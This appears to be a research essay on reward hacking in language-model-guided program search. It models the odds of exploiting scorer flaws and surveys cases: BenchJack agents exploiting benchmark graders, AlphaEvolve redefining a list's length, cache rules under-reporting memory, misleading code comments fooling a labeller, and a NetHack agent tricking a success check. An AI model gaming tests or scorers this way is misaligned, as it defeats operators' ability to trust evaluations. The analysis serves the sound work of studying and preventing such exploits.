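The scheduler's scorer can illustrate how a proposer's knowledge may lower or raise the number of tries, using invented probabilities. One flaw is that it uses the job lengths a candidate reports without checking them. This is a familiar kind of mistake, and a language model might exploit it once in 50 draws. A random edit would have to write a false length in the right place, which might happen once in a million draws.

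The same scorer also accepts start times before zero. Programs don't normally start a job at minute −40, so the model might write such a schedule once in 10 million draws. A random edit could produce one by turning a plus sign into a minus sign, perhaps once in 100,000 draws. The last column of the table uses 8,000 draws because Oved and colleagues gave each search method that many proposals per task.

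| Flaw and proposer | Chance per draw | Median draws to first exploit | Chance within 8,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, language model | 1 in 50 | 35 | over 99.99% |
| Familiar, blind search | 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 0.8% |
| Strange, language model | 1 in 10,000,000 | 6,900,000 | 0.08% |
| Strange, blind search | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 7.7% |

The model's knowledge is worth +14.3 bits on the familiar flaw and −6.6 bits on the strange one. Even with a single scorer, the same model can therefore find one flaw faster than blind search and another more slowly.

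The chance that a draw finds *any* exploit is the sum of the chances for each one, so the time to the first exploit depends mostly on the most likely one. With both flaws present, the model's median is still 35 draws, while blind search needs about 63,000. Once the operator fixes the familiar flaw, blind search is a hundred times faster than the model. But 8,000 draws would probably not be enough for either, so an operator with that budget would gain a lot from fixing the familiar flaw and could easily never learn of the strange one.

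When the chance of success is plotted against the number of draws on a logarithmic axis, multiplying a small *p* by a constant shifts the curve sideways and leaves its shape almost unchanged. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a similar pattern for honest problem solving. Within a model family, the curves showing the share of problems solved as attempts increased had similar slopes but were shifted sideways from one model to another. If exploits behave the same way, one could estimate the shift in bits by comparing two proposers.

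### Selection that the count leaves out

One draw from the model has the same chance of exploiting the familiar flaw as about 20,000 blind draws. The model needs fewer evaluations because training taught it to give almost no probability to the many broken or pointless programs that a blind search has to score and discard. Counting only the evaluations made during the search leaves out that training.

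Ortega and colleagues represent prior knowledge in the same way, as a reference set of options. The searcher inspects only options in this set, and the difficulty of the search depends only on what fraction of the set the target fills. Yudkowsky (2008) observes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a solution that is obvious to a person seems to require no search, although a chimpanzee would find it very hard. An exploit that a model writes on its first try may look like an accident for the same reason.

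The same number of evaluations can therefore apply more optimization pressure with one proposer than with another. An operator might limit every search to 1,000 candidates because random edits rarely exploit the scorer in that many tries. With this limit, random edits would have a 0.1% chance of finding the familiar flaw, but the model would find it almost every time. Even with 16 candidates, the model would have a 28% chance.

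The number of blind draws that one model draw is equivalent to differs from flaw to flaw. For the strange flaw, it takes 100 model draws to match one blind draw. So in the same run, a model can put very strong pressure on some flaws and hardly any on others.

A model selects among candidates before any are scored, by not writing programs it expects to be bad. This hidden selection does not add to the optimizer's curse, because only scored candidates can get lucky scores. If the model avoids writing 20,000 bad programs, those programs are never scored, so noise cannot make one of them look good.

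### Why no proposer is faster on every scorer

A proposer's probabilities for all possible candidates must add up to one. If there are only ten possible programs, blind search gives each a 10% chance per draw. A model that gives one program 50% has only 50% left for the other nine, or 5.6% each on average. Compared with blind search, the model gains 2.3 bits if the favoured program is the exploit and loses about 0.8 bits if the exploit is a typical program among the other nine.

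*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) gives a general limit on such gains. In the paper, a search problem consists of a target, such as a set of exploits, and a source of feedback. Suppose uniform random draws succeed at rate *p*. Across all combinations of feedback and targets of a fixed size, weighted equally, a search method can reach an average success rate of *q* or more on at most a fraction *p*/*q* of the problems. With the familiar flaw's numbers, a method can gain 14.3 bits or more on at most one problem in 20,000.

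Feedback does not remove the limit. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search methods perform equally well on average over every possible scorer for a finite set of candidates. Across all those scorers, the scores of candidates already tried carry no information about the rest, so a method that always moves toward better scores does no better than one that moves toward worse scores. The theorem covers any measure of performance based on the scores found, so it applies to the time to first exploit when a score threshold separates exploits from honest programs. It counts each distinct candidate once and ignores the proposer's own computation, so it does not show which method uses fewer tokens.

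Nobody would write most of the scorers in this average. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem. When all scorers in a collection are equally likely, the methods tie only if the collection is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a scorer's scores among the candidates always gives a scorer in the collection. Shuffling the scheduler's scores could give the top score to a program that crashes and the bottom score to a good schedule. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be closed under permutation. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) similarly objects that the set of all possible functions contains many unnatural ones that would never arise in practice.

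Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that no search method is favoured just because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. A method does well only if its biases match the problems it meets. Concluding that a language model finds flaws faster than blind search therefore requires evidence that scorers have the kinds of flaws described in the model's training text.

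People who write scorers repeat one another's mistakes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight recurring patterns, such as leaving the answers where the test-taker can read them or trusting output from the program under test. They then found these patterns throughout ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Training text describes many such mistakes, so a language model's knowledge quite plausibly matches the flaws in a scorer.

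The evidence is weaker for strange flaws. Wang and colleagues drew their eight patterns from exploits that someone had already noticed, and a coding agent then used them to guide its search of the benchmarks. A flaw that looks odd to both people and models would probably have escaped both steps. The patterns show that familiar flaws are common, but not what share of all flaws is familiar.

### When draws differ in price

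If each draw costs *c*, the average cost of reaching an exploit is *c*/*p*. Comparing proposers by cost means subtracting the base-2 logarithm of their cost ratio from the advantage in bits. If a model's draw costs 1,000 times as much as a random edit, the model loses about 10 bits. Its advantage on the familiar flaw shrinks from 14.3 bits to 4.3, and its disadvantage on the strange flaw grows from 6.6 bits to 16.6.

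The compute counted for each try should include running the scorer. If running the simulator takes as much compute as calling the model, a model's draw takes only about twice as much as a random edit, and the correction is one bit. The more compute the scorer takes, the more the comparison favours a model that needs few tries over blind search.

The number of tokens per proposal also depends on how the same model is used. A companion study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), counted the tokens in 600 runs with gpt-5-mini. On a task of scheduling database transactions, a proposal inside a search loop used 7.2 times as many tokens as an independent sample, mainly because the loop's prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones. For the loop to find an exploit in as few tokens as independent sampling, feedback would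 have to make each proposal about seven times as likely to be an exploit, a gain of 2.8 bits.

### Exploits that take several steps

Some exploits work only if several changes occur together. Wang and colleagues note that flaws that are harmless alone can combine into a chain. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their bits add.

Suppose an exploit requires three independent changes. In one draw, a random edit rule makes each change with probability 1 in 100, and a model makes each with probability 1 in 4. The random rule writes the whole exploit once in a million draws on average, and the model once in 64. The model is 25 times as likely to make each change, an advantage of 4.6 bits per change, or 13.9 bits in total. Random mutation failed to repair five bugs at once in the experiment by Lehman, Jain and colleagues for the same reason: the small probabilities of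 each change multiply.

A long exploit can include a step that the model rarely writes and still be easier for the model to find than for blind search. If the model makes one of the three changes only once in 10,000 draws, it falls 6.6 bits behind blind search on that step but is still 2.6 bits ahead overall.

Partial credit changes the result far more. If each change raises the score and the changes come in a fixed order, a search can keep each change while it looks for the next, so the draws needed for each change add up instead of multiplying. Random edits then need 300 draws on average instead of a million, and the model needs 12 instead of 64. The model's advantage falls from a factor of about 16,000 to 25.

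Because the scheduler has no completeness check, the score rises a little with every job that a program drops. Blind search can therefore exploit the flaw one dropped job at a time, without any knowledge of scorers. The model's knowledge should matter most for exploits that bring no reward until every part is in place.

### When feedback changes the odds

In a loop with feedback, *p* can change from round to round. As long as it stays small, the chance that no exploit has appeared is roughly e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of *p* over all draws so far. About half of all searches have found an exploit by the time *S* reaches 0.69.

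A steady rise in *p* can greatly shorten the wait. The model's *p* for the strange flaw starts at 1 in 10 million. If feedback doubled it after every 200 candidates, the median wait would fall from 6.9 million candidates to about 3,000. The doubling is an assumption. If no early candidate partly exploits the flaw, the scores might contain no clue about it.

Feedback can also lower *p*. When honest programs score well, they fill the next prompt, and the model may write more programs like them. If the model at first exploits a flaw once in 10,000 draws, and this probability halves after every 200 draws, *S* never exceeds 0.04, so the search has only a 4% chance of ever finding the flaw. Without feedback, half of all searches would find it within 6,900 draws.

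Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same search loop with 15 models on eight tasks and analysed 72,000 candidates. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and narrowed their search to the region around good solutions. This could raise *p* for an exploit a few edits from the best program and lower it for one far away. A model's performance without feedback explained only part of its success in the loop, so a *p* measured on independent draws may also poorly predict what happens over many rounds. They tracked scores and did not count exploits, so their data don't show whether narrowing the search more often raises or lowers *p*.

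### Where independence fails

Separate runs of a search are independent if they share no candidates, so the formula works for whole runs even when it fails for the candidates within a run. In the first study by Oved and colleagues, two of 40 runs of one method, AdaEvolve, won by leaving out nearly all of the transactions. If the true rate is 5% per run, the chance of at least one such winner is 14% in three runs and 87% in 40. Researchers who test a method with one to three runs, as many do, would usually miss the flaw. With only two cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

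Within a run, each new candidate is an edit of one that scored well, so exploits multiply after the first appears. In the companion study, three of 120 runs on the transaction task ended with an exploit as the winner. In the worst of these, more than a third of the candidates had the exploit's score, so that run alone contributed at least 67 exploits to the total of 24,000 candidates, or one in 358. If exploits had been independent draws at that rate, 43% of runs would have contained one, whereas an exploit won 2.5% of runs. Counting exploits in a log can therefore make a flaw look far easier to find than it is. Measuring the time to the first exploit avoids this error because later candidates don't affect it.

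Pooling different scorers causes another error. If the model has a 1 in 50 chance per draw on half of them and a one in a million chance on the other half, it exploits about 50% of the scorers after 500 draws and barely more after 8,000. Putting the average probability into the formula would give 99% after 500 draws. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same effect in honest problem solving. The chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly because a few very hard problems remain. A single scorer can also show this pattern if *p* depends on the prompt or the starting program.

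Small probabilities are also hard to measure. If 8,000 independent draws contain no exploit, *p* could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Comparing two proposers is harder still. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs was an exploit, compared with three of 120 for gpt-5-mini. If the three exploits were scattered at random among all 238 programs, all three would land among gpt-5-mini's about one time in eight. These counts are therefore too small to show that the two models differ.

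## Where has knowledge led a search straight to a flaw?

In several published cases, a language model seems to have used its knowledge to find a flaw in a scorer. In some, the model could read the scorer's code, and in others it had only general knowledge of how scorers work. Hardly any studies ran a blind search on the same scorer, so it takes some work to tell whether the model found the flaw because of what it knew.

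### Reading the scorer's code

BenchJack, the auditing system of Wang and colleagues, had the most help. A coding agent, Claude Code, does the work. It can read all of a benchmark's code, it has the list of eight recurring flaw patterns, and its instructions are to get the highest possible score without solving any task. An audit has three stages:

1. The agent sets up the benchmark and maps the places where the scorer handles anything that the test-taker controls.
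2. It searches the code for the eight patterns and records where each flaw is and how serious it looks. Conventional code-scanning tools assist it.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

The agent found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit covered less than 90% of the tasks because they vary so much.

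In three of the eight patterns, the test-taker is poorly isolated. It shares an environment with the scorer, can reach the reference answers, or has permissions it doesn't need. In another three, the scorer is open to manipulation because it runs code that the test-taker supplies, accepts output that the test-taker can alter, or uses a judging model that follows instructions hidden in an answer. The remaining two are loose text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. Shared environments and alterable output made the most benchmarks exploitable. Either flaw usually affects every task at once, so the exploit doesn't depend on what the tasks are about. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, a nine-line file made the tests report success.

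Random edits would almost never write nine working lines that don't raise the score until all of them are in place. Knowledge clearly mattered here, but BenchJack had three sources of it: the benchmark's code, the list of patterns, and the model itself. The main results include no blind search and no agent working without the list, so they don't show how much each source contributed. The list may account for a good part of the success, since a plain text search can find every line where a scorer executes supplied code, without a language model. Wang and colleagues built such rules into BenchJack, though they note that fixed rules miss errors of logic. Comparing attackers of different strength on SWE-bench would come closer to measuring what the model's own knowledge adds.

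An instruction to cheat is also a hint, because it implies that a high score is possible without honest work. Such hints can help a lot. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems, one of which asked for small examples of a certain kind of point set. On its own, AlphaEvolve found only modest constructions. When the researchers told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and in time essentially matched the known size. This example involved no cheating, but an agent that knows an exploit exists may benefit in the same way.

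Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits then almost always failed, but BenchJack's audit of the repaired versions found that only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The scheduler example had only one familiar flaw to fix, while real benchmarks often had another, particularly where the test-taker and the scorer ran in the same process. After three rounds of repair and attack on four better-designed benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on two, OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a different kind of search might still find one.

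Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an advice page for AlphaEvolve users, recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. This fits METR's observation that o3 hacked far more often where it could see the entire scoring function. But the page gives no measurements, and several of the exploits it warns about don't require reading the scorer. If the score adds up three parts, for example, a search guided only by the scores can end up raising the easiest part and neglecting the other two.

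### Learning about scorers from documents

Two experiments from 2025 changed what a model had read and then tested whether its behaviour changed. They come closest to a causal test of general knowledge, though neither involved a search loop.

The first study is *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude. In one set, Claude games its reward whenever it can, and this is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never does this and follows the user's intent. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length, but neither contains an example of it. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, using about 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second.

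They then gave the models tasks with a measure of success that was tempting to exploit. In one task, the models had to list likely campaign donors and were told that only the number of donors and their wealth would count, so a model could pad the list with people who had no interest in donating. In a much more blatant test, the prompt contained a short programming problem and the code that would grade the answer. The grading code had a flaw that let an answer replace the test, and comments in the code described the flaw.

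| Share of responses | No documents | Documents in which Claude hacks | Documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks on tempting tasks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacks on tempting tasks, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Attempts to replace the test, Claude Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

For the largest model, the first set of documents nearly doubled the rate of hacking, a gain of about one bit. Attempts to replace the test became 4.5 times as common, a gain of 2.2 bits. If every programming problem were equally likely to prompt an attempt, the median number of draws needed to get one would fall from about 3,500 to 770. Only the model given the first set ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

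Nobody had rewarded these models for hacking. Between reading the documents and taking the programming test, Haiku was reinforced only for formatting its answers properly. Reading the documents was therefore enough to lead the model to exploits it had never seen demonstrated.

It is less clear that the documents taught the models anything about scorers. The two sets used terms about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, yet they moved behaviour in opposite directions. They differed in their claims about how Claude behaves and whether hacking is worthwhile, so the effect looks more like a change in disposition than new knowledge of where scorers fail. The unmodified Haiku model could see the flaw and a description of it, but tried to use it only twice in 10,000 responses. A model can therefore know about a flaw and rarely try to exploit it. This low rate offers limited protection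 in a search loop, because selection will keep the one candidate in several thousand that does use the flaw.

One mid-sized model, however, did not hack more after training on the first set, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. The smallest model did not hack less after training on the second, perhaps because it had trouble staying on task. More realistic training afterwards reduced attempts to replace the test to zero or close to it, but small increases in milder hacking remained. The researchers also trained models to be helpful and then rewarded honest and hacking answers alike. All the models hacked more, and those trained on the first set reasoned about reward much more often than the others. So a tendency that training has suppressed may return once a scorer rewards it.

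The second experiment dealt with specific flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it must have found those from the descriptions. This is the clearest evidence that knowledge can lead a model to a flaw without trial and error. But the researchers had told the model which errors to expect and deliberately trained it to exploit some of them. To create a comparable situation, the scheduler's operator would have to publish a list of missing checks and then reward the model for exploiting a few.

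### Exploits nobody asked for

AlphaEvolve produces exploits even though the people who run it want real solutions. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system took advantage of weaknesses in a problem's set-up. Some of their verifiers were supposed to confirm a property everywhere, such as that a function is positive, but checked it only at certain points. A function could therefore pass even if it dipped below zero between those points. In other cases, the system exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model.

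The language model may not have known about the gaps between the points. In most of these problems, each candidate was itself a search program with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Such a program can try millions of constructions in one run. If it pushes a function as far as the verifier allows, it will tend to end up in the gaps whether or not anyone knew about them. The language model could therefore have written an ordinary optimizer whose blind search found the flaw, and those millions of tries would appear in a log as one candidate.

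In the user study by Bäuerle and colleagues, a mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had written its own list type and redefined its "length", presumably so that the evaluator would get a false count. Writing this exploit requires knowledge that scoring code often checks an object's length and that a program can define what that check returns. Deleting lines or changing numbers would not produce it.

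In the study, a critique agent also checked the problem set-up for flaws before a run started. The AlphaEvolve team had collected common patterns that lead to exploits and put them into the agent's prompt. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the agent was good at catching common problems early, but exploits remained common during the runs. One participant said that an experiment that seemed to be doing well was often cheating.

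If the screening removed most of the familiar flaws, then the search found less familiar ones, which would count against the view that language models exploit only textbook mistakes. But the agent may have missed some familiar flaws, and the study is qualitative, with no exploit rates and no comparison with runs that skipped the critique. The runs were also long. A search that generates 30,000 programs has a 95% chance of containing an exploit that the model writes only once in 10,000 draws. Exploits can therefore be common across runs even if the model is slow to find each one.

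Much shorter runs have also produced exploits. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write rules for choosing which objects to discard from a full cache. A cache simulator scored each rule by how often a requested object was already in the cache. Each rule stores its own data about every object and must report how much space that data takes, because the simulator uses the figure to decide whether another object fits.

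After 50 rounds of evolution, several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the score. After the researchers corrected the figures by hand, the best rule improved on a simple first-in, first-out policy by 1.2% to 13.7%, about as much as several human-written rules. In a separate test, they let a coding agent edit the simulator's code in ten independent attempts, and four of the resulting programs changed internal counters they were only supposed to read.

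Dwivedula and colleagues call all of these problems bugs or integration violations, and they may be right. Suppose an early rule stores 16 bytes per object and reports 16. The model then adds useful information to the rule but mistakenly leaves the reported figure at 16. The new rule scores well because it makes better decisions and uses extra space that isn't counted, so the search keeps it. A careless programmer could make the same mistake without knowing that the simulator relies on the figure. The model still needed some skill to write a more elaborate rule that works, but it needn't have used any knowledge of the scorer.

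The researchers also tried a narrow interface, in which the model could only choose among eight objects already picked out by a standard rule. This left no way to misreport memory but also little room for improvement, since the best rules barely beat the standard ones they started from.

### When ordinary text is the exploit

A scorer that reads text gives a language model a different way to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues built to create varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle that was supposed to require certain skills, such as handling text or searching a tree. A second model read the code to determine which skills the puzzle actually required. The system sorted the puzzles by the second model's labels, with the aim of filling as many categories as possible.

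In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began putting comments at the top of its code that listed impressive skills, while the code itself did something simple and unrelated. The labelling model mostly repeated those lists, so the categories filled up and the collection looked far more varied than it was. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

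Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying. The model may also have written the comment because the prompt asks for a puzzle that uses tree search and programmers describe their code in comments, and then failed to write such a puzzle. A sensible solution would contain the same comment, so the plausibility prior, which might keep a model away from strange exploits, leads it toward this one. Random edits to code would almost never produce an English sentence that misleads a reader, so a language model is far more likely to find this flaw, whatever its reasons for writing the comment.

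Judging models also have flaws of the opposite kind. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and a reward model scored the responses. Dharna and colleagues report that the search drifted toward prompts so unusual that the reward model classified safe responses as unsafe. The prompts didn't have to make sense to a person. Samvelyan's team replaced the scores with a judge that compared responses with one another, which was harder to exploit.

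### A stronger player finds a rarer trick

In the computer game NetHack, a player explores a dungeon whose layout changes every game. One standard test for learning agents is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game to train a reward model. They then trained an agent by trial and error, with the reward model's ratings as an additional reward. The agent succeeded in 40% of its games, on a task where earlier methods often failed.

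When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent was staying on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This makes the character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms in this environment had not found the trick.

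Among the published cases, this comes closest to comparing searches with and without a language model's knowledge on the same scorer, but the comparison isn't clean. The language model never chose a move. It contributed a sense of what progress in the game looks like, which it could have done without any information about how the success check worked. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the additional reward made the agent explore more deeply and so come across rare events such as hallucination. If so, the agent found the flaw because it explored better in general.

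The kind of knowledge that led an agent to a flaw affects which defense would help. Hiding the scorer's code, for example, does nothing against an agent that finds loopholes by exploring well. An operator whose scorer has just failed may not care about the difference, since the agent needed fewer tries either way.

### The same deletion in three runs

A language model can also produce a high-scoring exploit by accident, because selection favors accidental changes that score well, as it does in evolution without language models. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the edit that removed the cache program's length limit deleted only a few characters, which makes it a good test case.

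Two of four runs with 500 proposals each ended with a program with this same deletion as the apparent winner, and the deletion appeared again in a later run, at proposal 1,264 of 1,500. The repetition could mean that the model had noticed that the scorer did not check the length and kept returning to this flaw. The later run looks even more suspicious because the deleted characters were in a part of the file that the researchers had marked as off limits.

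However, the search software did not enforce those marks and its standard prompt did not mention them, so the model was not breaking an instruction. Earlier in the same run, it had cut another protected part, a data structure, from 22 fields to 5, with no apparent benefit. A model that damages code it shouldn't touch will occasionally do so in a way that raises its score. The later run used a model of about 35 billion parameters with its reasoning switched off, which also makes a deliberate plan less likely.

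A rough calculation supports the accidental explanation. The exploit turned up in three of the five runs, which had 3,500 proposals between them, or about one first appearance per 1,200 proposals. A blind mutation rule that deletes one part of a 500-part program at random would make this deletion about once in 500 tries. On these figures, the language model's knowledge is worth −1.3 bits. The number of parts is a guess, but any number between 300 and 3,000 gives a result within about two bits of zero. The exploit recurred because it was easy to reach and nothing scored higher, and a blind rule would probably have found it about as fast.

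Other search logs suggest that deletions like this are routine. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs from four search systems, with five language models and 16 tasks. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. If a deletion happens to disable a limit that the scorer doesn't check, the score jumps and nothing in the search favors restoring the line.

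The redefined list length in AlphaEvolve is stronger evidence of knowledge than the missing length cut. It required new code with a specific meaning, which would have been pointless unless something later checked the length. As a rule of thumb, an exploit is better evidence of knowledge if it requires many coordinated additions, doesn't raise the score until it is complete, and has no legitimate use. BenchJack's nine-line file meets all three conditions. The missing length cut meets none of them, and the under-reported memory meets none clearly.

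A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it exploited a flaw on purpose. In a transcript that Hu and colleagues published, the model listed what the grading code failed to protect, considered whether it could make the test always pass, and then wrote the exploit, so the exploit seems unlikely to have been an accident. But many search systems don't store such reasoning, and Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know how far they can trust it.

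### Replaying the step that found the exploit

Pelleriti and colleagues offer a more systematic way to separate insight from luck. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains over 10,000 programs with their scores, their parent programs and the exact prompts that led to them. Their software, EvoReplay, can send a saved prompt to the model repeatedly and score the new answers with the original evaluator. It can also change the prompt or the model.

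Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 steps at which a run had reached a new best score and repeated each prompt ten times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original program. At the median, they recovered 76% of its score. The researchers conclude that such gains are broadly reproducible from the same prompt, even though the specific program is not.

The 76% may overstate how well the model can repeat a discovery, because the prompt already contains a good parent program. A model that returns the parent with trivial changes will also recover most of the score. In one of the paper's examples, the repeated answers went back to the parent and still reached 96% of the breakthrough's score. Improvement over the parent would be a better measure.

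Nobody appears to have used EvoReplay on exploits yet, but the method would suit them. Suppose that a scheduler program that drops jobs first appears at proposal 600. A researcher could send the prompt for that proposal to the model 1,000 more times and count how many answers drop jobs, ignoring the original one, since its success is the reason for choosing this step. The same prompt could then go out with one kind of information missing. With invented numbers, the results might be:

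| Version of the prompt | Answers that drop jobs, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 200 |
| Without the scorer's code | 180 |
| Without the scores of earlier programs | 2 |
| Random edits to the same parent program | 5 |

The model writes the exploit in a fifth of its answers, which is clearly too often to be luck. The scorer's code made little difference, but the earlier scores made the exploit a hundred times as likely, a gain of 6.6 bits. Without those scores, the model would do no better than random edits. If the first row had also shown two answers out of 1,000, luck would be the best explanation.

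Ten repetitions are too few for this purpose. If none of the ten answers contains the exploit, its probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 repetitions, all without the exploit. Counting also requires checking whether each answer uses the same flaw, because an exact match with the original program would almost never occur.

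A replay also covers only one step. If the parent program already lost two jobs through a bug, the model may just have extended something that was working, and the more interesting step came earlier. The researcher would then have to go back to the last ancestor without the flaw. That should usually be possible because the lines of descent in EvoTrace are short, with the final program typically four steps from the starting program in programming contests and six in mathematics.

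A conventional optimizer could replace the language model in finding exploits that depend on exact numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of various runs and used such an optimizer to adjust their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best score of the run each came from, 13 matched or exceeded it. The optimizer had no information about what the constants meant, although a language model had chosen which ones to adjust and over what range. Applying the same procedure to a verifier that checks a function only at certain points could show whether adjusting numbers is enough to exploit the gaps between those points. If it is, we would learn little from the exploit about the language model that wrote the program.

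## When does a preference for plausible answers keep candidates near the intended solution?

A language model that rarely writes strange programs will rarely write strange exploits, but selection can still pick out a rare exploit. The remaining protection depends on the number of candidates and how easily the model finds the intended solution.

### A ceiling on independent draws

Suppose a proposer produces an exploit with probability *p* on each independent draw. The winner of *n* draws can be an exploit only if at least one draw is an exploit, and the probability of that is at most *np*, the sum of the individual probabilities. This bound is simpler and slightly looser than the waiting-time formula. With 200 draws and a *p* of 1 in 100,000, the winner has at most a 0.2% chance of being an exploit.

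The ceiling doesn't depend on the scorer. Whether the scheduler that drops ninety jobs scores 20 or 20 million, an exploit wins at most 0.2% of searches, because the scorer can only select from programs that the proposer writes. The ceiling also covers unknown flaws, since *p* counts all exploits together.

The operator can search more candidates when exploits are rarer. When one scheduler in a thousand was an exploit, the expected real rate peaked at about 20 candidates. If the share is one in 100,000 and everything else stays the same, the peak moves to about 1,250 candidates, where an exploit has only a 1.2% chance of winning.

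Jessica Taylor used the same reasoning to design a safer kind of AI agent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the risk of an agent maximizing a goal that omits something its operators care about. An agent told to make money on the stock market, for example, might do so even if it caused a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by how well they achieve the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so if a share *p* of that distribution is harmful, the agent does harm with probability at most *p*/*q*.

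Under best-of-*n*, as under a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, a candidate's chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its chance on a single draw. An exploit that turns up once in 100,000 draws would therefore win a best-of-200 selection at most once in 500 tries. Similarly, if a random candidate does harm *C* on average, the winner does at most *nC* on average.

All of this depends on the trusted distribution, which in a search loop is whatever the language model tends to write. If the model exploits a familiar flaw once in 50 draws, the upper bound on the chance of an exploit with 200 candidates is 400%, so it guarantees nothing.

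Operators also rarely know *p*. To be 95% confident that exploits will win no more than 1% of searches with 200 candidates, an operator needs about 60,000 draws without a single exploit, 300 times as many as the search uses. The operator also has to inspect those draws with something better than the flawed scorer. In a loop with feedback, the ceiling is the sum of the exploit probabilities at each draw, and these can rise as the search goes on.

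### Fluent prompts and lucky scores

A preference for ordinary text also limits how much a prompt can overfit, that is, do better on the problems used to choose it than on new ones. A short derivation from statistical learning theory guarantees this limit.

Suppose a search scores each prompt by its accuracy on *N* randomly drawn problems. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that this score exceeds the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most e^(−2*N*ε²). A search picks from a huge number of prompts, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. The trick is to choose a total failure probability *δ* and divide it among all possible prompts before seeing any scores. A prompt to which a language model gives probability *P* receives the share *P* × *δ*. Setting e^(−2*N*ε²) equal to that share and solving for *ε* gives

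gap ≤ √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, this holds for every prompt, however the search found it. Probable prompts received a larger share of *δ*, so their scores can mislead by less. For 15-token prompts, 1,000 problems and 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Prompt | ln(1/*P*) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 40 | 0.15 |
| Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 162 | 0.29 |

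A fluent prompt that scores 80% should therefore have a true accuracy of at least 65%, compared with at least 51% for a string of random tokens with the same score.

The number of candidates is sometimes a better basis for a guarantee than their fluency. If a model writes 200 prompts before it sees any scores, each can have an equal share of *δ*, and the largest gap is 0.064 even if the prompts are gibberish. A guarantee based on fluency under a language model is more useful for loops like OPRO, where each proposal depends on earlier scores and a simple count of candidates no longer works.

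Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so a "prompt" was a short description of each kind of object. Their search built descriptions one token at a time, trying about 49,000 tokens in each position and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors on the training images. A separate language model, LLaMA-7B, supplied *P*. Their bound has slightly larger constants than the formula above and would give 0.16 and 0.30 in the example.

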